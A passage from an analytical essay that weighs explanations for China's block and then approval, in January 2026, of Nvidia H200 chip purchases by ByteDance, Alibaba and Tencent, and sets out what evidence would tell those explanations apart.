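Regulators' treatment of Hong Kong is better evidence of their motives. They let companies ship H200s there while keeping most of them off the mainland. Neither protection of Huawei nor fear of dependence on Nvidia explains this difference, because a company that runs its chips in Hong Kong still needs fewer from Huawei and depends on Nvidia just as much. Fear of hidden functions explains it slightly better, because a chip in Hong Kong cannot help anyone map data centres on the mainland. The arrangement makes most sense as a way to keep chips nearby in case Beijing decided to admit more. In the meantime, Hong Kong's shortage of power for data centres would have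 kept companies from using many of them there.

The evidence best supports a combination of explanations. Beijing probably intended from December to admit only a limited number of H200s, mainly to keep its own chip industry growing and avoid relying on the United States. But it had not settled the limit when it approved the first purchases.

### Why the approval came within two weeks

China's shift from block to approval within two weeks was less sudden than it seems. Officials had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for their requirements in December, and the late-January approvals came within the period that Bloomberg's sources had predicted. The harsh instruction of 13 January was more unexpected than the approvals. The approvals also changed less than the headlines suggested, because the companies still could not import the chips.

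Most analysts attributed the approval to the companies' need for computing power. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, said the approval suggested Beijing was "prioritizing the needs of major Chinese internet companies". A Taiwan-based expert quoted by Semafor spoke of "extreme hunger for high-quality computing power". This is a good explanation of why Beijing approved any chips and why these companies came first, but it doesn't explain the date, because the companies needed the chips just as much on 13 January as two weeks later.

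The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua thought the need was less urgent. In March he told the Global Times that the large AI companies already had very strong computing power, and that many had become cautious about buying more since the second half of 2025 (倪 and 褚's *美考虑对中企买H200芯片“限购”* (2026)). This seems inconsistent with the size of the H200 orders and with ByteDance's reported plan to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips. His view fit the newspaper's argument that American controls had failed.

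Lobbying by the buyers could explain the date. The companies met officials on 13 January, so they could have objected then, and they stood to lose a great deal if the stop continued. But nobody has reported what they said at the meeting, or any later appeal. MERICS writes only that, because the subject was politically sensitive, Chinese technology giants had "cautiously signaled" their need for Nvidia chips. Its only named example is Wei, who had expressed support for imports to the Global Times before the stop.

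Huang's visit is the weakest of the suggested explanations for the approval, because regulators had approved the purchases in principle before he reached Beijing. Even Invezz's *China approves first imports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips during Huang's visit* (2026) mentions Bloomberg's earlier report of that approval.

Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the approaching summit. By Goujon's argument, Trump's visit gave Beijing a reason to hold the chips back, while Semafor took the approval as a sign of a "nascent US-China rapprochement" before the same visit. Because the visit could explain both the block and the approval, it is not strong evidence for either explanation. If Beijing had meant the approval as a gesture to Trump, it would also have had good reason to let the chips in by the time he arrived in May, but it had not let them in by then.

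A more mundane possible cause is the American rule itself. Chinese officials did not have its final terms, including the volume cap and the checks on remote users, until the United States published them on 13 January. Beijing could then judge roughly how many chips might come and what its companies would have to disclose. That would have given officials a reason to resume work on approvals around that time, though no source says they waited for the text. Of the suggested causes, only the rule and the 13 January meetings gave officials new information at the right time, and the evidence for both is circumstantial.

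### What evidence would separate the explanations

The NDRC's conditions, if it ever finished them, would be the most useful document for distinguishing between these explanations. A required ratio of H200s to Chinese chips would suggest that the aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers, especially if it ignored Chinese chips that the buyer already owned. A limit on the share of a company's computing that runs on American chips would better fit a fear of dependence, and inspections or restrictions on data would better fit a fear of hidden functions.

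A dated record of the approvals would help show whether China reversed its decision. If regulators had chosen the three companies before 13 January, the stop was almost certainly a holding measure. If they began choosing them only after the meetings, and on new instructions from senior leaders, a change of mind or a dispute that someone had to settle would be more likely. Someone who attended the meetings could also say whether officials described the stop as temporary. The accounts so far come from people who heard no reason for it.

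The explanation that China used H200 imports as leverage in trade talks lacks evidence of a specific demand. A participant in the talks would have to confirm that Chinese negotiators offered to allow the imports in return for something, such as access to foreign high-bandwidth memory, whose short supply limits Huawei's production.

Beijing's future conduct could help show which explanation is right even if none of these records becomes public. If Huawei delivers its new training chips late, Beijing would admit more H200s if it was rationing them to cover a shortage, but would have no particular reason to if it was bargaining. If Washington stopped sending the chips through the United States and Beijing then let them in, fear of tampering would look much more important than it does now.

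ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, and Beijing's response may provide an earlier test. The cards are probably meant for inference, which Chinese chips do best. If Beijing admits them in large numbers, it will be hard to argue that it kept the H200 out mainly to protect Huawei's sales or because it distrusted Nvidia's hardware. If it blocks them, as it did a similar card in September 2025, both explanations will become more likely.
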